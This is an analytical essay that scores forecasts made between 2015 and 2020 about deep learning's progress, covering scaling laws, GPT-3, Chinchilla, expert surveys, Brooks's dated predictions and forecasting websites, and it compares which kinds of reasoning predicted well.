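A lower loss did not necessarily bring more useful abilities, and other researchers had just argued that it was ceasing to bring them. They pointed out that doubling the size of the best language model had raised its score on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, by only 1.5 points, and wrote that more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the LAMBADA record from 68.0% to 76.2%, and to 86.4% when its input included some solved examples. The same examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points. The ability to use the examples came with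 size, and nobody would have predicted it from the small models' results.

GPT-3 did poorly on other tests, including some of reading comprehension and some of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It correctly answered 29.9% of the factual questions in Natural Questions, compared with 36.6% for a smaller model trained specially for such tasks. A bug had also left some test questions in the training data, although Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference on most tests.

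The GPT-3 paper got the cool reception that Gwern recalls because such a large increase in model size had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. One review was titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Opinion shifted after OpenAI let outsiders try the model. Standard tests had not measured much of what impressed users, such as its ability to write jokes or mostly working computer code. The paper later won a Best Paper award.

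### The mistake in the recipe

Two years later, DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as it trains on more text. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. The lowest loss comes when

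N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, model size (N) and the amount of training text (D) should both grow with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the model should be 3.2 times as large and trained on 3.2 times as much text. Three estimation methods gave exponents for model size between 0.46 and 0.50, far below the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated.

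Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind thought part of the difference came from how Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had handled the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and the loss improves as the adjustments get finer. The OpenAI team used the same schedule for all its runs and used the loss partway through to estimate what a shorter run would achieve. But a run designed to be short would have finished its fine adjustments by then and reached a lower loss. The DeepMind team thought this made training on less text look worse than it was and contributed to the advice to increase model size faster than data. Most of OpenAI's models were also much smaller than DeepMind's. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, later reproduced both results and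 traced the gap mainly to other causes. The OpenAI team had left out the compute used by the network's last layer, used a warm-up phase that was too long for small models, and not tuned the training settings to each model's size.

DeepMind tested the new rule. It had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, it trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. By the same rule, GPT-3's compute would have been enough to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

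This mostly supported the forecast that scale would keep working, because a given amount of compute could achieve more than Kaplan and colleagues had thought. It also nearly removed the conflict between their formulas. If data grows as C^0.5, the data formula lets the loss fall as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the compute formula requires. The limit at 10,000 petaflop/s-days came largely from the faulty recipe.

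DeepMind estimated that a model with a trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens of text, about 70 times what GPT-3 was trained on. That made a shortage of good text a much more serious threat.

Later work has mostly supported growing parameters and training tokens equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that when α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio stays almost constant at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) mentions a study in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text. Developers also have a reason to exceed 20, because smaller models cost less to run. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute implies about 39 tokens per parameter.

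### Arguments from the history of AI

Other optimists argued from history. In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. He said this helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually worked much better. He named two such methods, search and learning, and attributed their success to the falling cost of computation.

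The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who also published predictions about AI with dates attached, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere, into designing image networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture and into collecting and labelling the training data. He also objected that only very large companies could afford the computation, and thought this was an unsustainable way to make further progress.

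Brooks was right that progress would still need human ingenuity, which produced the Transformer, DeepMind's correction and the later training methods. But these were ideas for using computation well, which is compatible with Sutton's lesson, and systems that relied on built-in knowledge of grammar or mathematics did not catch up. Brooks was also right that few organisations could pay for the computation, but those few kept spending. Sutton's explanation also needs correcting, because most of the growth in training compute came from larger budgets, not cheaper chips.

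Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in response to GPT-3, suggests why predicting text might lead to general abilities. A model first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar, and each step removes less of the remaining loss than the one before. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has to guess between "he" and "she" loses one bit over 73 characters, or about 0.014 bits per character. People notice the wrong word at once, but it barely affects the average loss. Mistakes in logic or in following a plot are rarer still. A model that keeps lowering its loss must therefore eventually learn to avoid them, and small improvements late in training may matter more than large ones early on.

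Gwern admitted that this argument had never seemed convincing before GPT-3, because it might have required more text than exists or impossibly large models. The argument also doesn't predict which ability will appear at which loss. Gwern wrote "I don't know" in answer to the essay's own question about what larger models would learn.

The essay makes an error in comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2. It says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but 3.3 is a base-2 logarithm, while 1.73 appears to be a natural one. (The formula from Kaplan and colleagues, which uses natural logarithms, gives 1.76 for GPT-3.) In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so it fell by only a quarter. The essay then extends the curve to a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute and gets a loss of 1.24, a further fall of 28%. In consistent units the next percentage fall would be slightly larger than the last,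 which makes the case for scaling stronger than Gwern realised. Developers have not published the losses needed to test the 1.24 forecast.

Gwern expected developers to scale up by another 100 to 1,000 times, which they did by 2025. But in the same essay Gwern called it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". By March 2022 Google, DeepMind, AI21 Labs, and Microsoft with Nvidia had all built language models with more than 100 billion parameters. The race became much faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Only months earlier, Gwern had predicted in another essay that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to such models. Gwern later called this "the most important wrong prediction" in that essay.

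### Radiologists, one-second tasks and self-driving cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He was close on some narrow tasks. In January 2020 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a network had beaten six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. But radiologists read many kinds of scan, compare them with a patient's history, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. In 2026 hospitals still employ and train them. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, although it used AI widely. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis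 of images.

Andrew Ng wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in November 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it "either now or in the near future". By the five-year deadline, software could label pictures and transcribe clear speech, but it still got some easy judgements wrong. For example, the HellaSwag test involves choosing the sensible ending to a story or set of instructions. Reading the options takes more than a second, but choosing takes people little thought, and they get 95.6% right. The best system scored 85.6% in 2020 and 93.9% by early 2022. Current models handle most quick judgements about text and pictures, so Ng's rule now looks much better than it did at the deadline.

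In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told *Fortune* that cars would have complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla missed all three dates. It opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. By then Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was selling driverless rides in several American cities, and it began 2026 with a few thousand cars.

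Driving is hard to automate because it requires high reliability. By Ng's rule it should have been easy, since it consists largely of decisions that take a second or less. Suppose a person averages 30 miles an hour and crashes once every 500,000 miles, or every 60 million seconds of driving. A system that gets each second right with a probability of 99.99% makes a mistake about every three hours. Even if only one mistake in a hundred causes a crash, it crashes about every 8,000 miles. In 2022 Gwern added that cars could not carry the hardware for the largest models, and that the cars' makers had too much invested in older systems to switch easily.

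### Verdicts

The first table covers forecasts about what deep learning would be able to do.

| Forecast | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, July 2017 | Vision scores rise with the logarithm of the data. **Right** | Much more data will still bring modest gains. **Right** |
| Hestness and colleagues, December 2017 | Error follows a power law in four fields. **Right** | Larger datasets and networks will predictably improve accuracy. **Right** |
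| Hestness and colleagues, September 2019 | The same. **Right** | Specified amounts of data and parameters will reach the image and word targets. **Partly right** |
| Sutton, March 2019 | General methods have won because computation got cheaper. **Partly right** | They will keep winning by a large margin. **Right** |
| Brooks, March 2019 | Progress still depends on human ingenuity, and few can afford the computation. **Right** | Relying on so much computation is unsustainable. **Wrong** |
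| Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 (the scaling laws) | Loss falls as a power law in compute. **Right** | Larger models will keep performing better. **Right** |
| Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 (the scaling laws) | Data needs grow much more slowly than model size. **Wrong** | Transformers may peak near 10,000 petaflop/s-days. **Wrong** (hedged) |
| Gwern, 2020 (after the scaling laws) | GPT-3 stayed on the curve. **Right** | A further 100 to 1,000 times is feasible and useful. **Right** |

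Gwern's broader hypothesis, that scale is the secret of general intelligence, is too vague to score by December 2026. The GPT-3 paper and Gwern's essay both extended the scaling curve from Kaplan and colleagues, so they count as one argument in a comparison of kinds of reasoning.

The second table covers forecasts about adoption and the automation of jobs.

| Forecast | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
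| Musk, 2015, 2016 and 2019 | Tesla is close to full autonomy. **Wrong** | Driverless Teslas will arrive by the stated dates. **Wrong** |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years. **Partly right** | Hospitals should stop training them. **Wrong** |
| Ng, November 2016 | None stated | AI can soon automate any mental task of under a second. **Partly right** (hedged) |
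| Gwern, 2020 (after the scaling laws) | Few organisations believe in scaling. **Right** | GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race. **Wrong** |

The gap between the tables is large, but the forecasts were not equally hard to get right. "Larger models will perform better" gives no date and does not say who will build the models. When Brockman gave a rate for the growth of compute, he was badly wrong. Hinton and Musk each named a job and a deadline, and people still quote them partly because they were wrong.

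The forecasts also depended on different things. Researchers can plot a loss curve from small models before anyone builds a large one. They had no comparable curve for whether hospitals would rely on a program, or for the rare situations that confuse a self-driving car. These programs and cars had to perform well on tests to be adopted, but good test results did not settle questions of reliability, legal responsibility and cost.

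Some forecasts about adoption were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Hinton and Musk expected change too soon in medicine and transport, where errors can kill. Gwern expected too little change among software companies, which could release a chatbot to millions of people within days and correct it later.

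## Forecasts with dates and probabilities

Between 2016 and 2020, several hundred machine-learning researchers answered surveys about when AI would master particular tasks. Predictions with deadlines also came from Brooks, the annual State of AI Report, and users of forecasting websites. These forecasts can be scored more strictly than the remarks covered so far because they include dates and probabilities. The researchers expected progress in language and mathematics to come later than it did and progress in robotics to come sooner, and those surveyed in 2018 were badly wrong about training compute.

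### The 2016 survey and its first scoring

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The team contacted 1,634 people in May and June 2016, and 352 replied. For each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, at least 24 researchers forecast when it would be feasible. Some gave the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. In the combined forecasts, 20 of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

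In the first thorough scoring, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had happened, while the researchers' dates implied about 9. Several cases were debatable, so Levermore gave a range of 7 to 15. The researchers' Brier score was 0.19, and it got worse if every date was moved 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times nearer. Shuffling the dates among the tasks worsened it to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

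Still, a score of 0.19 is only a modest success. Someone who knew that ten of the tasks would be achieved, but not which ones, could have given every task a 31% probability and scored 0.21.

Levermore's rounding probably makes the researchers look slightly worse than they were. Suppose they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten. A straight line between those points gives about 24% at five and a half years, when Levermore checked the forecasts, but he rounded down to 10%. Rounding raises the squared gap from 0.57 to 0.81 if the task happened and lowers it from 0.06 to 0.01 if it did not. If the true chance is 24%, rounding adds (0.24 − 0.10)², or about 0.02, to the expected score.

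The number of successes also depends on who counts them and when. Zhang and colleagues counted only two by January 2022, Atari games and poker, whereas the 2016 answers implied about four. Some of the increase from two to ten reflects real progress, because Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* dates six of the tasks to 2022 or 2023. The rest comes from different standards and task lists.

### The same tasks in December 2026

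The survey's ten-year horizon passed in mid-2026. The table below re-scores twelve tasks from four areas, chosen because the evidence is reasonably clear. It leaves out tasks that are not yet due and have an uncertain status, such as writing a *New York Times* best-seller (forecast for 2049), so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate for all 32.

Brooks (2026) gives the best summary for robots in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He wrote that progress on jointed robot hands had been very slow and that learning methods had failed to speed it up. He is a long-standing sceptic, but he has also founded companies that put robots into homes and warehouses.

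| Task | Even chance by | What happened | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Asterisk gives 2021 | Sooner |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Asterisk gives 2023 | Sooner |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2026 | Asterisk gives 2022, which is generous, since models of that year often invented facts | Sooner |
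| Explain a program's moves in a game | 2026 | Asterisk gives 2022. The explanation only had to feel complete to a layman, so it need not be the true reason | Sooner |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Contest problems are much easier than the research problems that AI has since helped to solve | Sooner |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals, without help | 2059 | AI has produced such proofs, but "routinely" and "without help" are open to dispute | Sooner, on a lenient reading |
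| Win at poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top players in 2019 | About on time |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 did so in 2020 | Sooner |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a leading professional 5–0, but Zhang and colleagues did not count the task as achieved | Disputed |
| Beat the best humans at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Not achieved by January 2022 | Later |
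| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | No robot could do this by the date | Later |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No general-purpose robot could do this by the date | Later |

If the dates had been well judged, about half the tasks should have come early and half late. All four language and programming tasks came three or four years early, and the two mathematics tasks came decades early. Even if nobody accepts the research task as achieved until 2035, it will have come 24 years before the date the researchers forecast. Both robotics tasks came late, and the results for games were mixed. Levermore noticed a similar pattern in 2023, with faster progress than expected in text and code and slower progress in games and robotics.

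The date in the Atari forecast depended heavily on how the survey answers were combined. Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' probabilities for each year and got an even chance by 2025. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers from the same 2016 survey, took the median of the curves' parameters, and got late 2033. Agent57 reached the milestone before either date. In autumn 2019, about half a year before DeepMind announced Agent57, a new group of researchers still put the even chance at 2024.

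### Dates for human-level AI

Over the next three years, researchers moved their forecast dates for many of the narrow tasks earlier but hardly changed their date for human-level AI. The surveys used different definitions, so the table gives each one.

| Survey | What machines would have to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
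| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 90% of the tasks that people are paid to do | 2043 |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 99% of those tasks | 2068 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 2060 |

The 2018 figures come from *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which is based on 164 complete responses collected at three AI conferences. Respondents at the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the other two. Differences in who was surveyed may therefore explain part of the 17-year gap between 2043 and 2060 for two rather similar targets.

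Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Yet the new respondents of 2019 gave earlier dates than those of 2016 for 13 of 18 narrow tasks. Their date for AI writing a best-seller was about 25 years earlier, and their date for it winning the Putnam mathematics contest was 29 years earlier. There was no significant correlation between people's dates for the tasks and their dates for human-level AI. Researchers seem to have treated writing novels or winning mathematics contests as a separate matter from doing most human work.

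The wording of the questions changed the answers more than three years of progress did. In 2016, some researchers were asked when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. The questions are logically similar, but the answers implied an even chance after 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. In a smaller example from Levermore, the median answer to when AI would have an even chance of composing a Top 40 song was ten years, but the median probability given for this happening within ten years was 27.5%.

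### What researchers expected of compute

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the survey question most directly related to returns to scale. They showed respondents OpenAI's chart from *AI and Compute*, in which training compute doubled every 3.5 months, and asked how likely the trend was to continue for five and for ten years. The respondents' combined probability for ten years was above 75%.

Ten years of such doublings would multiply compute about 20 billion times. Starting from OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in 2028 would take about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, nearly seven million times as much as Grok 4. At the chip prices used earlier for GPT-4, it would cost about a hundred times the world's annual economic output. Carey published the calculation that ruled this out in the same month as two of the conferences. The deadline is two years away, but the forecast is already certain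 to fail, so a probability of 75% gives a squared gap of 0.56.

Some respondents may have read the question as asking only whether compute would keep growing exponentially, which it did, at a slower rate. But the chart they were shown had a specific slope, and people who design networks do not necessarily know what their employers can afford.

The survey also asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited compute. Just over half of respondents said the pace would at least double. The rest expected a smaller gain, which suggests that many experts in 2018 did not see compute as the main obstacle. These answers cannot be scored because researchers will never have unlimited compute.

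Another set of answers shows overconfidence. The survey included four questions about the near future, such as whether highly autonomous cars would be available by the end of 2019. Of 157 experts, 41 answered 0% or 100% to at least one of them. A forecaster who gives such an answer and is wrong gets the worst possible Brier score, 1.

### Brooks on the end of deep learning

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) settled all those dated before 2030. Five of them were about how people would come to see deep learning.

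Brooks's first two predictions were easy. He expected academics to be discussing deep learning's limits by 2017, which they already were when he wrote, and the technical press to be reporting them by 2018, which it did. His third was that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. At the start of that year, Brooks (2020) thought the press was "still not quite at the tipping point". A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) wrote, "So we are there." His main evidence was a headline in *The Economist*, "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". That story is about limits, and a technology can have limits without its era being over. Press coverage is also poor evidence about the technology itself, since GPT-3 came out the same year as that story.

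Brooks's fourth prediction was that venture capitalists would realise, no earlier than 2021, that a start-up needed more than "X + Deep Learning". In January 2021 he conceded that he had been too pessimistic, because many investors had already seen through the hype. That concession now looks premature, because over the next five years investors put far more money into companies built on deep learning than ever before.

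In the fifth forecast, Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. He now counts large language models as that next big thing. The timing fits, since they became famous in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and the Transformer paper had appeared in June 2017. But language models are deep networks trained by back-propagation, so they are hardly "beyond deep learning". Brooks admits that he had no idea language models would fill the role, and at the start of 2023 he still thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbols. Read literally, his prediction has not yet come true, and the forecast period has another year to run.

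His view of GPT-3 makes it harder to give him full credit. In the January 2021 scorecard he compared it to a ouija board and wrote that its ramblings "will not let it be part of any serious product". A reader asked in the comments why he had ignored how Transformers improved with scale. His prediction came one day after this audit's window closed, so it gets no verdict, but it proved wrong within two years.

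Many of Brooks's other predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date. He wrote that robots would not be delivering parcels from a van to inside a front door before 2028. By 2026 he had seen no plausible demonstration, so he counted the prediction as correct, though he now thinks such deliveries will take much longer. Because a forecast of this kind fails only if something happens too early, scoring it can show that Brooks was too pessimistic but not that he was too optimistic. He has been open about this, and says that overall he was a little too optimistic, especially about robots.

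He also forecast that a conversational agent on the market in 2025 would remember long-term context and avoid repetitive patterns, which was too optimistic. He still counts the forecast as unfulfilled because the memory requirement has not been met, although he grants that language models made such agents much more fluent.

### The State of AI Report and forecasting websites

Each annual State of AI Report ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) lists them all. The 2018, 2019 and 2020 reports contain 22 predictions, of which the authors graded 12 as hits, 3 as partial and 7 as misses. Most are about company deals, drugs or politics, and only a few are about whether deep learning would keep improving.

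In 2018 the authors predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate and that no major alternative would appear. They later graded this prediction as only partial, because it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate". That seems too strict, since no serious rival had appeared by 2019. They also predicted in 2018 that DeepMind would make a breakthrough in StarCraft, and counted AlphaStar's 5–0 win as a hit. That win did not settle the StarCraft task in the 2016 survey, which required beating the best players at least half the time.

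The authors graded their 2020 forecast more generously. They had predicted that the race to build larger language models would continue and produce the first model with 10 trillion parameters. They counted this as a hit because Microsoft had demonstrated the training of models with up to 32 trillion. But Microsoft had shown that its software could handle a network of that size, which is much less than producing a finished model. Parameter count was also a poor thing to forecast, because DeepMind's Chinchilla soon gave developers less reason to increase it.

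Another prediction from 2020 was that attention-based networks, such as the Transformer, would expand from language to computer vision and achieve the best results there. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* notes that the prediction came before Google published its Vision Transformer. By the next report, attention-based networks ranked first on ImageNet. The forecast mattered for the debate about scale because it implied that one design could make use of more compute in several fields.

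Metaculus, a website that scores users on the accuracy of their forecasts, had a question about these grades. According to Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 forecasters expected about four of the eight predictions to come true, and the report's authors judged that five did. The forecasters did fairly well, but they were partly predicting how lenient the authors would be.

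The closest match to the fear of an AI winter was a Metaculus question from June 2018, in which Anthony (2018) asked for the value of an "AI Winter index" at the end of 2021. The community forecast was −0.632 and the result was −0.5. The forecast was close in index points, but it does not give the probability that funding would collapse, which is what people worried about a winter wanted to know.

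A second example of a misreported forecast is in Bayesian Investor's *Another AI Winter?* (2019), which said that Robin Hanson saw the AI boom of the time as similar to earlier ones and had made a prediction about it at a conference. The post now carries a correction saying "not exactly", because Hanson had only proposed a topic for others to forecast. He therefore gets no verdict here.

Most questions about benchmarks came too late. Metaculus opened the first round of a tournament on AI progress, with $43,500 in prizes for accuracy, in mid-December 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported that in February 2021 the site's users expected a "first AGI" in 2036. That was 24 years before the researchers' date for human-level AI, but the target was much easier. A single system had to pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the mathematics part of the SAT, do well on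 a test of language comprehension and play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### What a date adds

A deadline makes it possible to score a forecast's timing as well as its direction. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, and it later graded the prediction as a miss. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, so without a date the prediction would now look like foresight. The report's review of its own accuracy found that its misses had more to do with timing than direction.

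Dates also make changes of mind visible. Researchers' forecasts about the Putnam contest shifted by 29 years between 2016 and 2019. But someone who wrote in 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" could become much more or less hopeful and still use the same words.

But a forecast with numbers is still hard to score if its target is vague. The median respondent in the 2018 survey thought that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and that the share would reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year deadline passed in 2023, but there is no agreed list of tasks to count, so the forecast is no easier to score than one without numbers.

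### Verdicts

The 2016 survey keeps its Brier score of 0.19. The other forecasts that concern deep learning's progress or reputation get the usual verdicts.

| Forecast | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks, January 2018 | The technical press will report on deep learning's limits by 2018 | **Right** |
| Brooks, January 2018 | The popular press will start saying by 2020 that its era is over | **Partly right** |
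| Brooks, January 2018 | Investors will want more than "X + Deep Learning", no earlier than 2021 | **Too vague to score** |
| Brooks, January 2018 | The next big thing beyond deep learning will emerge between 2023 and 2027 | **Partly right** |
| State of AI Report, 2018 | Deep learning will dominate for another year without a major alternative | **Right** |
| Respondents to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, summer 2018 | Compute will probably keep doubling every 3.5 months for ten years | **Wrong** |
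| State of AI Report, 2020 (after the scaling laws) | The race for larger language models will continue and reach 10 trillion parameters | **Partly right** |
| State of AI Report, 2020 (after the scaling laws) | Attention-based networks will achieve the best results in computer vision | **Right** |

The score for Brooks's prediction about the next big thing is the most debatable. He gave a range of years and said that the key papers already existed, and both details fit language models very well. He loses half the credit because he said it would be "beyond deep learning", the part of the prediction that bore on whether returns to deep learning would diminish.

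## Which kinds of reasoning predicted well

Most of the forecasters who were wrong started from a true premise. Not counting repeats of the same argument, thirteen forecasts had a true premise, but only three of them reached the right conclusion. All three extrapolated from a measured curve.

### The combined record

The table sorts the verdicts by the argument behind each forecast. "Curve" means extending a measured trend in its own units, "budget" means arguing from what companies can afford, and "mood" means drawing conclusions from attitudes and publicity. "Compute" is the general claim that computation works better than hand-built knowledge. "Judgement" covers people who gave a date or a rule of thumb with little further argument. A dash means the forecast lacked that part or has only one verdict. The table omits the 2016 survey of researchers because it has a Brier score instead of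 a verdict.

| Forecast | Year | Reasoning | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantin, limits in image recognition | 2017 | Curve | Partly right | Too vague |
| Sun and colleagues, more pictures | 2017 | Curve | Right | Right |
| Hestness and colleagues, larger datasets | 2017 | Curve | Right | Right |
| Chollet, vision and speech | 2017 | Curve | Partly right | – |
| OpenAI, compute trend | 2018 | Curve | Partly right | Wrong (hedged) |
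| Brockman, spoken (repeat) | 2018 | Curve | Partly right | Wrong |
| Brockman, written (repeat) | 2018 | Curve | Partly right | Partly right |
| Survey respondents, compute trend (repeat) | 2018 | Curve | – | Wrong |
| Hestness and colleagues, specific targets | 2019 | Curve | Right | Partly right |
| Kaplan and colleagues, larger models | 2020 | Curve | Right | Right |
| Kaplan and colleagues, peak of Transformers | 2020 | Curve | Wrong | Wrong (hedged) |
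| Gwern, further scaling (repeat) | 2020 | Curve | Right | Right |
| Thompson and colleagues, error targets | 2020 | Curve | Right | Too vague |
| Carey, end of the compute trend | 2018 | Budget | Partly right | Right |
| Garfinkel, slower progress | 2019 | Budget | Right | Wrong (hedged) |
| Brooks, unsustainable computation | 2019 | Budget | Right | Wrong |
| Pesenti, slower growth in compute | 2019 | Budget | Wrong | Right |
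| Pesenti, a wall | 2019 | Budget | Partly right | Wrong |
| Thompson and colleagues, limits on compute | 2020 | Budget | Right | Partly right |
| Chollet, programming out of reach | 2017 | Missing ability | Partly right | Wrong |
| Hinton, back-propagation | 2017 | Missing ability | – | Too vague |
| Marcus, a wall | 2018 | Missing ability | Right | Wrong (hedged) |
| Marcus, common sense | 2018 | Missing ability | Wrong | Wrong (hedged) |
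| Marcus, learning by prediction | 2018 | Missing ability | Right | Partly right |
| Marcus, need for other techniques | 2018 | Missing ability | Right | Too vague |
| Piekniewski, AI winter | 2018 | AI winter | Partly right | Wrong (hedged) |
| Marcus, downturn after driverless cars | 2018 | AI winter | Right | Wrong (hedged) |
| Piekniewski, corporate interest | 2018 | Mood | Wrong | Wrong (hedged) |
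| Gwern, no arms race | 2020 | Mood | Right | Wrong |
| Sutton, general methods win | 2019 | Compute | Partly right | Right |
| Musk, driverless Teslas | 2015–2019 | Judgement | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hinton, radiologists | 2016 | Judgement | Partly right | Wrong |
| Ng, one-second tasks | 2016 | Judgement | – | Partly right (hedged) |
| Brooks, technical press | 2018 | Judgement | – | Right |
| Brooks, popular press | 2018 | Judgement | – | Partly right |
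| Brooks, investors | 2018 | Judgement | – | Too vague |
| Brooks, next big thing | 2018 | Judgement | – | Partly right |
| State of AI Report, no rival to deep learning | 2018 | Judgement | – | Right |
| State of AI Report, 10 trillion parameters | 2020 | Judgement | – | Partly right |
| State of AI Report, attention in vision | 2020 | Judgement | – | Right |

The totals below leave out four rows because Brockman and the survey respondents relied on OpenAI's chart, and Gwern relied on the curve from Kaplan and colleagues. Piekniewski's forecast of an AI winter could also count as a curve argument, since it began with image recognition, but he concluded that funding and interest would collapse.

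| Reasoning | Forecasts | Premise right / partly / wrong | Conclusion right / partly / wrong | No scorable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 9 | 5 / 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 / 2 | 3 |
| Budget | 6 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 0 |
| Missing ability | 6 | 3 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 3 | 2 |
| AI winter | 2 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 |
| Mood | 2 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 |
| Compute | 1 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
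| Judgement | 10 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 2 | 1 |

### Where each kind of argument broke down

Curves predicted best when they related error to data or compute, a relation researchers could measure on small networks and check on larger ones. OpenAI's chart plotted compute against time, and how fast companies buy chips is a business decision that can change from year to year. OpenAI warned in the post that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last. The other failure, the predicted peak of Transformers, came from a badly measured relation between data and model size.

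An older study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), also found that quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. OpenAI's chart is an exception to the finding about timing, because compute kept growing but at a very different speed from the chart's trend.

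Even a good scaling curve predicts only the quantity it measures. According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), scaling laws track how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as deep comprehension. This objection describes the formula fairly. Kaplan and colleagues could use it to forecast a lower loss, but not that a model would one day do professional software work.

Forecasts based on budget arguments were right about compute but wrong about progress in the field. Carey correctly predicted the end of the compute trend, and Pesenti correctly predicted slower growth in compute. In both cases the claim was only that tenfold annual growth would not last. The three wrong forecasts went on to predict that the field would slow down, hit a wall or be unable to continue in the same way.

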